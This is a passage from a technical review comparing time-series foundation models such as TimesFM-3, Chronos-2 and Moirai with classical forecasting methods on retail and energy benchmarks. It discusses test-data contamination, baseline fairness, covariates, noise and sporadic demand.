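The network's weights stay the same throughout. Exponential smoothing estimates $\alpha$ from the bread's own sales, whereas the network takes those sales only as input and continues them using patterns learned from other series. A foundation model is therefore a global model whose training data don't need to include the shop's products. It can still infer an effect from the history it receives. In Google's example, an ice cream seller supplies past and planned promotions, and the forecast rises by about 20% on each planned promotion day.

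Chronos-2 also accepts covariates and several related series, but its attention compares each patch with later patches as well as earlier ones. Salesforce's Moirai 2.0 is closer to the older TimesFM models: a transformer that reads the patches in order and outputs quantiles. In fev-bench, it forecast each series separately, without covariates. Recurrent networks are still competitive. TiRex uses an extended form of the LSTM instead of a transformer, and it also forecast each series separately, without covariates.

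### GIFT-Eval

*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) contains 23 datasets, including M4, with 144,000 series from seven domains. Varying the time interval and forecast horizon gives 97 test configurations. The last tenth of each dataset is for testing. The benchmark divides every error by that of the seasonal naive forecast, so a score of 0.8 means an error 20% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's.

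The original comparison included naive and seasonal naive forecasts and automatic versions of ARIMA, ETS and Theta, as well as eight neural networks trained on each dataset and four families of foundation models. It left out tree-based models, which won M5, and covariates, such as the prices and events those models used.

Only four of the 97 configurations contain sales data. These are some of the results from 2024:

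| Model | Error of the quantile forecasts (CRPS) | Percentage error of the point forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| AutoTheta | 0.503 | 0.826 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.483 | 0.772 |
| Moirai, large | 0.406 | 0.671 |
| Chronos, large | 0.384 | 0.703 |
| DeepAR, trained on each dataset | 0.368 | 0.739 |
| PatchTST, trained on each dataset | 0.367 | 0.751 |
| TimesFM | 0.365 | 0.683 |

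The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is in practice close to the average pinball loss over many quantiles. TimesFM's CRPS was 24% lower than AutoARIMA's, but DeepAR and PatchTST did practically as well. Pretraining therefore saved the work of training a network on the sales data without making the quantile forecasts more accurate. For point forecasts, TimesFM's error was only 12% lower than AutoARIMA's, but it was also lower than that of either trained network.

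The early foundation models did much worse than PatchTST on long horizons. On short horizons, TimesFM scored 0.645 and PatchTST 0.628 (lower is better), but on the longest ones TimesFM scored 0.654 and PatchTST 0.437. Aksu and colleagues attribute this gap to errors building up in recursive forecasts, which TimesFM-3 avoids by forecasting the whole horizon at once.

Newer models have since moved to the top of the leaderboard. Salesforce announced Moirai 2.0 as the most accurate by MASE among models that had not trained on the test data. In 2026, Jain and Sen reported that TimesFM-3 ranked first among pretrained models on the leaderboard, and first on fev-bench and TIME, a newer benchmark with 50 datasets. However, Google ran these comparisons of its own model and reported only average ranks, which don't show how large the lead is. A rerun of a smaller model, t0-alpha, in Towards Data Science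 gives some idea of the current margins on GIFT-Eval. Its MASE was 28% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's and its CRPS was 51% lower, and TiRex did slightly better.

### fev-bench

The 100 tasks in fev-bench come from 96 datasets, and 46 of the tasks include covariates. Twenty are retail tasks, including some that use data from M5, Favorita and the German drugstore chain Rossmann. When a dataset has few series, models forecast it from up to 20 different dates, but the M5 tasks use a single test period.

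The point forecasts are scored with MASE. For quantile forecasts, Shchur and colleagues average the pinball loss over nine quantiles and scale it in the same way. To combine tasks, they use the skill score

$$S = 1 - \left(\prod_{r=1}^{R} \frac{E_r}{E_r^{\text{naive}}}\right)^{1/R},$$

where $E_r$ is the model's error on task $r$, $E_r^{\text{naive}}$ is the seasonal naive forecast's error, and $R$ is the number of tasks. A skill score of 30% means that the model's error was typically 30% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's.

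| Model | Skill score, point forecasts | Skill score, quantile forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 35.5% | 47.3% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 30.2% | 42.2% |
| TiRex | 30.0% | 42.6% |
| Moirai 2.0 | 27.2% | 39.3% |
| CatBoost (gradient-boosted trees) | 23.7% | 23.0% |
| LightGBM | 21.7% | 21.0% |
| DeepAR | 17.5% | 29.1% |
| Statistical ensemble | 16.4% | 20.7% |
| AutoARIMA | 11.6% | 21.3% |
| AutoTheta | 11.0% | 5.5% |
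| AutoETS | 2.3% | −26.8% |
| Seasonal naive | 0% | 0% |

Subtracting one score from another understates the relative differences in error. Chronos-2's error is 0.645 times the seasonal naive forecast's and AutoARIMA's is 0.884 times, so Chronos-2's error is 27% lower than AutoARIMA's. It is also 34% lower than AutoETS's and 23% lower than that of the statistical ensemble, the four-method median that came sixth in M4. TimesFM-2.5, the predecessor of TimesFM-3, has 17% lower error than the ensemble and 9% lower error than CatBoost.

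Shchur and colleagues don't report a separate score for retail. The ranking hardly changed when they gave each of the seven domains equal weight, but a model's average lead across electricity, web servers, hospitals and retail could still be much larger than its lead in retail alone. The M5 competition showed that there can be little room to improve forecasts of a single product's sales.

The foundation models were also fast. The median running time per 100 series was 0.8 seconds for Chronos-2, 3.5 for AutoETS, 20 for AutoARIMA and 147 for the statistical ensemble. The comparison isn't exact, because the pretrained models ran on a graphics processor and the statistical ones on ordinary processors. It also leaves out the time spent on pretraining, though the developer does that only once. At this rate, Chronos-2 would forecast all 30,490 M5 series in about four minutes. That is fast enough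 for nightly forecasts, whereas the 200 networks tested on M3 could reasonably be called too slow.

However, a shop may not be allowed to use the top-ranked model. Google's licence limits the downloadable weights of TimesFM-3 to non-commercial use outside production systems, according to *Google releases TimesFM-3* (van Weelie, 2026).

### Contamination: has the model trained on the test data?

A zero-shot score is only fair if the test data are new to the model. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the datasets behind 22 published models. Of the 401 datasets they found, only 6%, or about 24, were absent from every model's training data. A dataset that one model trained on can still be a fair test for another, so this doesn't mean that 94% of the published scores are contaminated. But very few public datasets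 would allow a fair comparison of all 22 models.

Lag-Llama was trained on a set of Australian electricity data that served as an unseen test for Chronos and TimesFM. Overlaps like this are hard to find because the same data appears under different names, scales and lengths in different collections. One set of electricity data is called "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL" in a third.

Contamination can also be indirect. A model trained on one stock index up to the end of 2020 has information about the March 2020 crash that helps it forecast a different index for the same month. Meyer and colleagues tested this by training two versions of a small transformer on 484 series, only seven of which were stock indices. The index data ended in December 2019 for the first version and December 2020 for the second. Both then forecast the S&P 500, which neither had trained on. Until the beginning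 of May, the average error was about 217 points for the first version and 190 for the second. After that, the errors were practically equal.

The effect can be much larger when the series are closely related. Rodrigo and Ortiz forecast passenger numbers on the Madrid metro in an experiment cited by Meyer and colleagues. Including bus, train and road traffic from the test period in the training data reduced the error by 43%. A retailer could see a similar reduction if a model had trained on other shops' sales from the test weeks.

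It is less clear how much contamination inflates the scores of a large released model. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) tested Chronos on daily rainfall records from American weather stations, some of which are in its training data. They compared 299 stretches that matched the training files value by value with 300 stretches from nearby stations that weren't in the files. Chronos was slightly worse on the records it had trained on. After they adjusted for how hard each record was to forecast, the data were consistent with an advantage from contamination of at most 5% to 6% of the model's training loss.

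They then added copies of rainfall records to the training data of several models and continued training. Most models had to process an exact copy 8 to 80 times before their forecasts of that record improved noticeably. Chronos had processed each day of the rainfall records only about once in its original training, which would explain why the advantage was so small.

This result is reassuring for Chronos but doesn't apply to every model. TimesFM also improved on records when the planted data contained only near-copies or mixtures of them, and its original training went through the data several times. The study could reliably detect only differences of 11.5% or more, and it covers one kind of data. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier test in which Aksu and colleagues retrained Moirai without the GIFT-Eval training data, and its scores got worse on most of the affected datasets.

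The rainfall data also showed a problem with MASE that matters for slow-selling products. About 73% of the days were dry, so the median forecast was zero on most days, whichever model produced it. The smallest Chronos model had exactly the same MASE as each of the larger ones on at least 97% of the records. For a product that sells on one day in four, a benchmark based on MASE may also fail to distinguish a good model from a poor one.

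Both benchmarks now depend on developers to report overlaps between training and test data. Since August 2025, GIFT-Eval has marked models trained on its test data. In fev-bench, a model trained on a task's data gets the score of an older model, Chronos-Bolt, for that task. Chronos-Bolt's scores replaced those of Moirai 2.0 on 28 tasks and TimesFM-2.5 on 10, so Moirai's score in the table partly reflects Chronos-Bolt's results. When Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai and the ten tasks where any other model's score had been replaced, the other models ranked in the same order.

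They don't count it as an overlap if a model was trained on, say, the daily version of a dataset and is tested on the weekly one. Meyer and colleagues argue that this should count, because both versions contain the same trends and seasons. They also want every test to use data recorded after the training data of all the models compared. TS-Arena, a live benchmark, takes a similar approach by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Testing on generated series is another way to avoid overlap, and one experiment has done this with TimesFM-3.

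Direct contamination probably doesn't explain most of Chronos-2's lead. Its developers report no overlap with any fev-bench task. Its 27% lead over AutoARIMA is also several times the limit that Yang and colleagues found, though they measured a different kind of error on an older version of the model. Indirect contamination is harder to rule out, since all the tasks use public data from past years.

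### Are the baselines strong enough?

AutoETS did suspiciously badly in fev-bench. Its point forecasts were only 2.3% better than the seasonal naive forecast, whereas exponential smoothing was 21% better in M5, by that competition's score. AutoETS's quantile forecasts were 27% worse than the seasonal naive forecast's, even though AutoETS beat other models more often than the seasonal naive forecast did. A few very poor results probably account for most of the 27% gap.

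The set-up put the statistical methods at a disadvantage on some tasks. To save time, Shchur and colleagues gave them only the last 1,000 values of each series, while Chronos-2 could use 8,192. With hourly data, 1,000 values cover about six weeks. The researchers also limited the seasonal cycle to 200 steps. A day has 288 five-minute steps, so the statistical methods couldn't model the daily cycle on about a dozen tasks with one-minute or five-minute data. AutoARIMA exceeded the six-hour time limit on four tasks, where it received the seasonal naive forecast's score.

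These limits matter less for demand data, which are usually daily, weekly or monthly. When Shchur and colleagues gave each time interval equal weight, Chronos-2's lead over the statistical ensemble on quantile forecasts shrank from 34% to 27%. A statistical method given full histories and suitable seasonal cycles would presumably narrow the lead a little more, but the set-up is unlikely to explain all of a gap this large.

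The comparison with tree models is less certain. *TempusBench*, another benchmark project, criticises existing comparisons for treating models such as XGBoost unfairly because the comparisons lack consistent tuning rules. Shchur and colleagues searched for good ways to prepare the inputs for LightGBM and CatBoost, but they used only recursive models, whereas the M5 winner also used direct models and a loss function suited to slow-moving products. A lead of 9% to 15% over a generic tree model is therefore weak evidence that a foundation model would beat a tree model that a retailer has refined on its own data for years.

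The generic version is the fairer comparison for a company without such a model, because the company's realistic alternatives to a foundation model are an automatic statistical method or a tree model with standard settings. On these benchmarks, a good foundation model was more accurate than either.

### Promotions and other covariates

Most of the models in fev-bench did not use covariates. Chronos-2 could, and on the 42 tasks with covariates that change over time, using them raised its skill score for quantile forecasts from 40.9% to 47.0%, which corresponds to a 10% lower error. Forecasting related series together helped much less, raising the skill score from 54.4% to 55.0% on the 35 tasks where this was possible. A shop would therefore probably gain more from supplying its promotion calendar than from forecasting the sales of different products together.

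A model can improve accuracy by 10% on average without making full use of the information it receives. Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, built SimpleTimeBench, a set of very simple tests, to check how well models use that information. In some tests, the covariate is the series to be forecast, shifted earlier in time, so a model only needs to copy its values. Orders that customers place with a bakery two days in advance would be an imperfect version of such a leading indicator.

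Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto, a model from the software company Datadog, made little use of a perfect indicator. On random walks, where past values don't help predict the direction of the next change, Chronos-2's error without the indicator was 1.02 times that of repeating the last value. With the indicator, the ratio fell only to 0.98, though it could have been close to zero.

Ghoroghchian and colleagues then compared Chronos-2 with DLinear on the flow of the Delaware River, using measurements from a second location about 14 hours upstream. They also ran an artificial test in which the covariate contained NVIDIA's future share price:

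| | MASE without covariate | MASE with covariate | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| River, DLinear | 8.82 | 6.69 | 24.2% |
| River, Chronos-2 | 7.16 | 6.74 | 5.9% |
| Share price, DLinear | 11.29 | 4.29 | 62.0% |
| Share price, Chronos-2 | 10.56 | 9.90 | 6.3% |

DLinear had 840 parameters and trained for a few minutes on these data, whereas Chronos-2 made its forecasts without training on them. Without the covariate, Chronos-2 was more accurate in both tests. With it, the two models were almost equally accurate in the river test, and DLinear was far more accurate in the share-price test. A simple model trained on the right indicator can therefore match or beat a large model that makes better use of history.

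The cause seems to be mainly what Chronos-2 learned. Further training on leading indicators reduced its errors on those tests by 17% to 24%, so its design can use them. But further training on all the simple patterns at once brought only small gains. The three models also reacted too weakly to exponential growth, so their forecasts could be too low for a product whose sales are growing rapidly.

These results don't apply directly to planned promotions. In SimpleTimeBench, the model receives only past values of the covariate and has to infer the delay. A promotion calendar gives the right value for each future day, which makes the task easier. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 both accept such calendars. Ghoroghchian and colleagues did not test TimesFM-3, so its ability to use a leading indicator is still unknown.

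A promotion may also be unlike any in the sales history. If a shop has only ever cut the price of rye bread by 10%, its data contain no example of a 40% cut. *WhatIf-Bench (2026)* tests whether models forecast accurately when covariates, such as price, take future values that the models haven't encountered.

Managers also have information that isn't in the dataset, such as an email about roadworks outside the shop. In *Introducing GIFT-Eval-CTX*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could use descriptions of future events to improve forecasts. Their benchmark has 10,000 tasks from 20 datasets, including retail data. Each description covers the general course of the series, such as a rising trend, and the timing and size of individual events, such as a temporary spike.

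Language models given only the history were less accurate than forecasting models. Adding the descriptions cut the error of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 40.7% and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 by 29.6%. MoiraiAgent, which combines a language model with forecasting models and can run code, had an error 36.3% lower than that of the best model that used only the history.

A shop shouldn't expect gains of this size. Liu and colleagues chose periods in which forecasts from history alone had failed, and their software wrote the descriptions from what actually happened. A manager usually knows when a promotion will start, but the forecast has to estimate its effect on sales.

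## Thirty datasets: how noise and length of history affect the ranking

A foundation model can lead on average over 100 tasks and still be worse on a particular company's data. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (Jerome and Simon, 2026) looks for the conditions that decide which is better by comparing foundation models with classical methods on 30 public datasets, using different amounts of training data. The foundation models were better at every training size on 16 datasets. On 6 others, a classical method overtook them with at most 5% of the data, and on the remaining 8 it needed 20% or more. Neither noise nor length of history was a good predictor of which group a dataset fell into, though this may be partly due to the study's design.

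### The break-even point

The first 60% of each series was available for training and the last 20% for testing. Jerome and Simon trained four classical methods (seasonal naive, ETS, ARIMA and XGBoost) on the most recent 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 100% of the training data. Six foundation models, all versions of Chronos-Bolt, Moirai or Lag-Llama, made zero-shot forecasts. The break-even point is the smallest training size $n$ at which the best classical method has a MASE at least as low as that of the best foundation model:

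$$n^* = \min\{n : \text{MASE}_{\text{classical}}(n) \le \text{MASE}_{\text{foundation}}\}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $n$, because the foundation models could always use the history up to the test period, within their input limits. The classical methods also forecast from that history, but their parameters came only from the smaller training set.

These are some of the results with all the training data:

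| Dataset | Training values | Best foundation model, MASE | Best classical method, MASE | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, hourly | 15,782 | 0.369 | 0.454 (seasonal naive) | none |
| Pedestrians, hourly | 13,355 | 0.381 | 1.291 (XGBoost) | none |
| Dominick, weekly retail data | 54 | 0.227 | 0.232 (ARIMA) | none |
| Exchange rates, daily | 4,552 | 1.742 | 1.615 (seasonal naive) | 91 |
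| Wind farms, every minute | 316,224 | 0.269 | 0.230 (ARIMA) | 6,324 |
| Hospital, monthly | 50 | 1.218 | 0.831 (ETS) | 25 |
| Sunspots, daily | 44,354 | 0.661 | 0.683 (XGBoost) | 22,177 |

On three of the 16 datasets without a break-even point, including Dominick, the foundation models' final lead was under 5%. The comparison also uses the best of six foundation models and the best of four classical methods, both chosen after the test, which slightly favours the foundation models because there are more of them. A company has to choose before it sees the results, and no classical method was a safe choice. ARIMA was the best of the four on 11 datasets, seasonal naive on 7, and ETS and XGBoost on 6 each.

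### How much the length of history mattered

Jerome and Simon rarely observed a classical method catching up as data accumulated, although the three groups suggest that this often happens. They ran a classical method only if it had at least 15 training values and one full season. On ten of the 14 datasets with a break-even point, a classical method won at the first training size where they ran one. For the hospital data, 20% of the training set is only 10 months, which was too short, so they first ran classical methods on 25 months, and one of them won. This counts as a late break-even, although the same method might have won with 15 months.

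Classical methods lost with less training data and then won with more on only four datasets. On two of these, the daily M4 data and the sunspots, the foundation models were ahead again with all the training data.

On 13 long datasets, XGBoost was the only method that more training data could improve. To save time, Jerome and Simon fitted ETS and ARIMA to at most the last 200 training values. Even 2% of the training data on these datasets was more than 200 values, so both methods had the same parameters at every training size. The seasonal naive forecast has no parameters to fit.

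Comparing short datasets with long ones avoids this problem. With all the training data, the foundation models were ahead on 7 of the 14 datasets with fewer than 700 training values, and on 11 of the 16 longer ones. A difference this small could be chance, but it does not support the idea that foundation models do best where history is short.

### Measuring noise, season and forecastability

Jerome and Simon calculated several features of each series to see whether they could predict its group. Their noise ratio compares the typical change from one period to the next with the overall spread:

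$$\sigma_r = \frac{\text{SD}(y_t - y_{t-1})}{\text{SD}(y_t)}.$$

The ratio is close to 0 for a smooth series and about 1.41 for independent noise. But it counts every quick change as noise, even a predictable one. If a shop sold exactly 31 loaves every weekday and 49 every Saturday, the ratio would be 1.55, higher than for independent noise, although the seasonal naive forecast would never be wrong.

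Seasonal strength does separate the two. A program first splits the series into a trend $T$, a seasonal pattern and a remainder $R$, then calculates

$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R)}{\text{Var}(y - T)}.$$

The rye bread's Saturday peak has a variance of 45. If random variation adds a variance of 100, the seasonal strength is 1 − 100/145, or about 0.31.

Spectral entropy treats the series as a sum of waves and measures how evenly its variance is spread over their frequencies. With $p_k$ for the share of frequency $k$ among $m$ frequencies,

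$$H = -\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} p_k \log p_k.$$

$H$ is 0 for a single wave and about 1 for pure noise. It is 0.5 if ten out of 100 frequencies share the variance equally. Many researchers use $1-H$ as an index of forecastability.

This index can also mislead. The exchange rates had a spectral entropy of 0.18, one of the lowest in the study, yet the seasonal naive forecast beat every other classical method and every zero-shot model. Exchange rates drift slowly compared with their long-run range, so slow waves dominate the spectrum and entropy is low, but the direction of the next change is close to random. *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) defines forecastability more strictly, as the largest improvement that the available information could make to a probability forecast at a given horizon.

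Classical methods caught up early on the less noisy datasets. Jerome and Simon had expected the opposite, because they thought pretraining would contribute little on noisy series. The median noise ratio was 0.05 for the six early datasets, 0.25 for the 16 that foundation models dominated and 0.44 for the eight late ones. The early group consists mostly of smooth series, such as exchange rates and weather, on which simple extrapolation is hard to beat. Given what the noise ratio measures, the result is better evidence about smoothness than about unpredictable demand.

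They then trained a random forest to predict a dataset's group from four features that are quick to calculate: training length, seasonal strength, noise ratio and average autocorrelation (how closely a series resembles its own recent past). They tested it on each dataset in turn after training it on the others. It was right for 40.0% of the datasets, while always guessing the most common group would have been right for 53.3%. It correctly classified none of the six early datasets and two of the eight late ones. Thirty datasets are very few for this task, and the boundary between early and late partly reflects the minimum training size. Other research is more encouraging about such measures. *The Spectrum Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that measures based on the spectrum have limits, but it cites a comparison of 51 models on 28 datasets in which foundation models beat light baselines when spectral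 predictability was high.

### A rule for short seasonal series

Jerome and Simon's one rule is that a company should start with a zero-shot foundation model, without fine-tuning, if a series has fewer than 700 training values and a seasonal strength of at least 0.05. The company should compare the model with classical methods again as history accumulates. Two years of daily rye bread sales, about 620 values, would meet both conditions.

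The rule applied to ten of the 30 datasets. With less than 20% of the training data, classical methods lost on four of them and had too few values to run on the other six. With all the training data, the foundation models were still best on six of the ten. The rule is a reasonable starting point, but the evidence for it is weaker than "ten out of ten" suggests. On six datasets, the foundation models won with little data because the classical methods were left out, although simple exponential smoothing can produce a forecast from a handful of values. Jerome and Simon also chose the threshold of 700 after seeing the results, to include an illness dataset with 579 training values. The next longest dataset has 4,383.

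For all other series they recommend a pilot that compares a zero-shot model with the four classical methods trained on 5–10% of the data. A company that already has the full history can instead test all the methods on it by forecasting from several past dates.

The rule also leaves out global models, which many retailers could train on all their products. *QuitoBench* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of model on 1,290 series of application traffic from the payment platform Alipay, none of which overlapped with public pretraining data. Neural networks trained on Alipay's data were more accurate than foundation models when both received only 96 past steps, but less accurate when they received 576 or more. This is probably because the trained networks had already learned Alipay's typical patterns, while a zero-shot foundation model has to infer them from the history it receives.

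### Fine-tuning made short series worse

Jerome and Simon also tried fine-tuning, which continues a foundation model's training on the data to be forecast. Their main method was LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. With all the training data, the best LoRA model beat the best zero-shot model on 16 of 30 datasets, but the median improvement was only 0.6%. It was more than 5% better on three datasets and more than 5% worse on 11. Error increased most on short series, by 52% on the weekly M4 data and 51% on the monthly M4 data.

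Adjusting all the weights was riskier. When fine-tuned this way on at most 5% of the hospital data, the largest Moirai model had a MASE of 20 to 26, compared with 1.22 without fine-tuning.

These results are a good reason not to fine-tune a large model on one short series. They provide little evidence about fine-tuning on thousands of products, because each model here learned from a single series. *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026), a comparison on energy data, reports that Chronos-2's developers recommend fine-tuning only for collections of roughly a hundred series or more. *FETS Benchmark* also tests Chronos-2 after fine-tuning on one series at a time, with mixed results. The fine-tuned version was the most accurate model in 18% of the experiments, more than any other, but its median error was 0.599, compared with 0.573 for the same model without fine-tuning or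 covariates.

### One averaged series per collection

The greatest weakness of the break-even study for anyone forecasting product demand is how it handles datasets that contain many separate series. Jerome and Simon took a sample of the series, usually of up to 50, dropped the shortest, cut the rest to equal length, put them on a common scale and averaged them. If 38 series remain and their noise is independent and equally large, the average has about a sixth of the noise of a single series.

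Averaging reduced the only retail dataset, Dominick, to one series of 90 weeks. Classical methods could run on it only with all 54 training values, so the foundation models' lead "at every size" comes from a comparison at one size, where they led by 2%. Because averaging removes much of the variation that makes individual products hard to forecast, a shop ordering individual products can learn almost nothing from this result.

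Averaging also leaves little data for testing. The averaged monthly M3 series has a test period of about 17 months, enough for only one forecast. On that forecast, ARIMA had a MASE of 0.602 and the best foundation model had 2.061. One forecast of one series is weak evidence, especially when the original collection has 1,428 monthly series.

Some of the foundation models' wins may be due to weak competitors. The limit of 200 values kept ETS and ARIMA from learning from long histories. Jerome and Simon also capped the season at 24 steps, so for weekly data with a yearly cycle, both methods had to assume a 24-week season that doesn't exist. This may explain part of the gap on the weekly illness data, where the best foundation model had a MASE of 1.767 and ETS had 2.760. XGBoost, which used 100 trees with fixed settings and no adjustment for trends, had the worst average MASE of the four, at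 2.43.

Contamination could also have helped the foundation models, since Jerome and Simon chose public datasets from earlier benchmarks. They don't list this as a limitation. On the other hand, they didn't use covariates and tested models older than Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3, so a current foundation model might win on more datasets.

### Adding noise to chaotic systems

Datasets differ in many ways, so comparing noisy ones with smooth ones can't isolate the effect of noise. Gilpin (2021), in *Chaos as an interpretable benchmark for forecasting and data-driven modelling*, could vary the noise deliberately because he generated his series from 131 chaotic systems, including models of weather, food webs and electrical circuits. In a chaotic system, fixed equations determine every value, but tiny differences at the start grow quickly, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast.

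Gilpin compared 16 forecasting models, including ARIMA, exponential smoothing, Theta, a random forest, an LSTM, a transformer and N-BEATS. Each learned from a single series of 150 or 1,000 values, covering ten typical cycles, and forecast the next two cycles. Without noise, the transformer and N-BEATS had the lowest median errors, even though they had only one short series to learn from.

Gilpin then retrained the models at increasing noise levels. Their errors differed most when there was little noise and converged as the noise became larger than the signal, as expected, since no model can predict random noise. The order of the models stayed fairly stable, so noise mostly reduced the networks' lead without reversing it. But the random forest got noticeably worse even when the noise was only a fifth as large as the signal, and a simple regression on waves overtook several more complex models.

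Gilpin attributes the networks' success partly to the smoothness of chaotic series, yet simple methods won on smooth series in the break-even study. The results probably differ because the two kinds of series are smooth for different reasons. The next change in a chaotic system follows from its recent states, and a flexible model can learn how. An exchange rate can look just as smooth while its next change is almost random, so a flexible model has little to gain.

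Pretraining does not replace learning a particular system's rules. In *Noise Titration* (2026), a specialised model called FERN had a mean squared error of 21.6 on a chaotic weather model with drifting parameters. The pretrained models Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 had errors of 83.8 and 78.6.

Product sales rarely follow such exact rules. Gilpin's series also have no holidays, promotions or days with zero sales, so the experiment shows how noise affects a comparison but not which model a shop should choose.

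### Forecastability in energy data

The FETS benchmark is closer to practical demand forecasting. Its 54 datasets include electricity use, heating and car charging, as well as power generation and prices. Obermeier and colleagues compared foundation models with a random forest and with recursive and direct versions of XGBoost, but didn't test ETS or ARIMA. They tuned the tree models much more carefully than Jerome and Simon did, with automatic selection of inputs and 250 tuning trials.

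The error measure was the RMSE divided by the average absolute value of the series. Chronos-2 with covariates had a median error of 0.472, and TiRex-2, the successor of TiRex, had 0.474. The better XGBoost version had 0.611, so Chronos-2's error was 23% lower. The lead varied greatly between types of data:

| Type of data | Chronos-2 with covariates | Best tree model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
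| National and industrial electricity use | 0.038 | 0.052 | −27% |
| Market prices | 0.308 | 0.456 | −32% |
| Wind and solar generation | 0.347 | 0.508 | −32% |
| Gas, coal and battery output | 0.355 | 0.406 | −13% |
| Power grid flows | 0.379 | 0.460 | −18% |
| Car charging and parking | 0.740 | 0.838 | −12% |
| Heating | 0.762 | 0.892 | −15% |
| Household electricity use | 0.791 | 0.783 | +1% |
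| Grid balancing | 2.45 | 2.55 | −4% |

In the five categories where Chronos-2's error was below 0.4, its lead ranged from 13% to 32%. In the four harder categories, its lead was at most 15%, and a tree model was slightly ahead on household electricity use. This fits Gilpin's result, although the categories also differ in other ways, such as how much weather forecasts help.

Obermeier and colleagues compared each dataset's forecastability index, $1-H$, with forecast accuracy. The correlation was 0.69 for Chronos-2 across its three modes (with covariates, without them and fine-tuned), and 0.80 for Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 with covariates. Xue and colleagues also found that forecastability was the main influence on difficulty. Average errors were 3.6 times as high for their hardest type of series as for their easiest.

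The index is therefore useful for judging how accurate a forecast is likely to be, but these correlations don't show whether a more complex model will beat a simpler one.

As expected, errors fell steadily as Obermeier and colleagues combined more households, companies or charging stations. A longer input history helped up to about 2,000 steps, which is three weeks of quarter-hourly data. A shop would need more than five years to collect 2,000 daily sales figures, so it can't simply use the same number of steps.

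Contamination is a smaller concern here than in the break-even study. Obermeier and colleagues found none of their datasets in the training data the developers disclosed. On the datasets least likely to have leaked, Chronos-2's median error was 0.38, 17% lower than XGBoost's 0.46.

### Horizon, difficult series and anomalies

Jerome and Simon averaged across series, but Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2024) examined series individually in *Forecasting with Deep Learning*. They compared NHITS, a successor to N-BEATS that processes a series at several time resolutions, with six classical methods on 99,140 series from M3, M4 and a tourism competition.

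NHITS had the lowest average sMAPE, but its lead depended on the horizon. It was about as accurate as Theta and ETS one period ahead, and more accurate at the end of the horizon (18 months, eight quarters or six years). In a larger follow-up with 24 methods, ETS and Theta beat every other method one period ahead, and NHITS was best at the last horizon (Cerqueira, Roque and Soares, 2025, *ModelRadar*). The 200 networks tested on M3 in 2022 had shown much the same pattern.

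A model can also be more accurate on average without being more accurate on most series. In the first study, NHITS beat Theta on only about half of the series. Part of its advantage came from avoiding very bad forecasts. When each method was scored on the 5% of series it forecast worst, NHITS had the lowest average error. For a company with thousands of products, having fewer very bad forecasts may be worth more than a small improvement in typical ones.

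Cerqueira and colleagues defined difficult series as the 5% with the highest seasonal naive errors. NHITS still led on these series, but by much less. The follow-up used the worst 10%, where simple exponential smoothing had the lowest average error. Noise is one possible reason, but the seasonal naive forecast also does badly on series with a strong trend, so difficult series aren't always noisy.

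Classical methods did better on anomalies, which are values outside the seasonal naive forecast's 99% prediction interval. ETS had a lower average error than NHITS on these values in both studies. However, a manager can't choose a method on this basis, because nobody knows in advance which weeks will be anomalies. Selecting weeks by their outcome can also make a method look better than it is because it happened to forecast too high or too low. In a shop, many anomalies come from promotions, which the manager does know about, but none of the methods in these two studies received information about promotions.

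## An experiment on generated series, including sporadic demand

Most tests of foundation models use public data, which the models may have trained on. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, avoided this problem by generating 7,200 new series from nine known processes. For forecasts up to 12 periods ahead, TimesFM-3 was never far behind the best method, while every classical method failed badly in at least one case. AutoARIMA was clearly better on data from a seasonal ARIMA model once it had at least four years of monthly values. On sporadic demand, TimesFM-3's point forecasts were close to zero, which gives a low absolute error, but ordering stock to match them would leave the shelves empty.

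### Nine processes and a protocol fixed in advance

Each process is a formula that includes random numbers. In the simplest one, values fluctuate around 100, and 70% of each value's distance from 100 carries over to the next. A program generated 200 series for each combination of process and history length (24, 48, 96 or 200 values), and held back the next 12 values of each series for testing. These series didn't exist when Google trained TimesFM-3, so the model can't have memorised them. It may still have an advantage on familiar kinds of series, because its training data included synthetic series.

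The classical methods were seasonal naive, Theta, AutoETS, AutoARIMA and the average of the last three methods' forecasts. They received the correct season length, which a company would normally know, while TimesFM-3 received only the history.

Ebrahim and colleagues fixed the processes, methods and statistical tests on 8 September 2026, before they made any forecasts. This makes it harder to choose favourable results afterwards, although the only evidence for this order is the file dates on their own computer. They also wrote down five expectations, none of which fully held. For example, they expected classical methods to lead by the most on short series generated by a classical model, but these methods mostly led on longer seasonal ones.

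The table shows how TimesFM-3's average MASE compared with that of the best classical method. Negative numbers mean that TimesFM-3 was more accurate.

| Process | Matching classical family | 24 values | 48 | 96 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the last value | ARIMA | −5% | −2% | −1% | −1% |
| Depends on the last value and last error | ARIMA | −2% | −4% | −4% | +1% |
| Wandering level with a trend | ARIMA | +6% | +2% | +4% | +2% |
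| Seasonal ARIMA | ARIMA | +28% | +28% | +27% | +31% |
| Trend and season | ETS | +1% | +14% | +7% | +10% |
| Sudden jump in level | none | +5% | −5% | −4% | +2% |
| S-shaped growth | none | +5% | −23% | +17% | +2% |
| Sporadic demand | none | −22% | −26% | −26% | −26% |
| Changing volatility | ARIMA, for the average | −4% | 0% | +1% | +1% |

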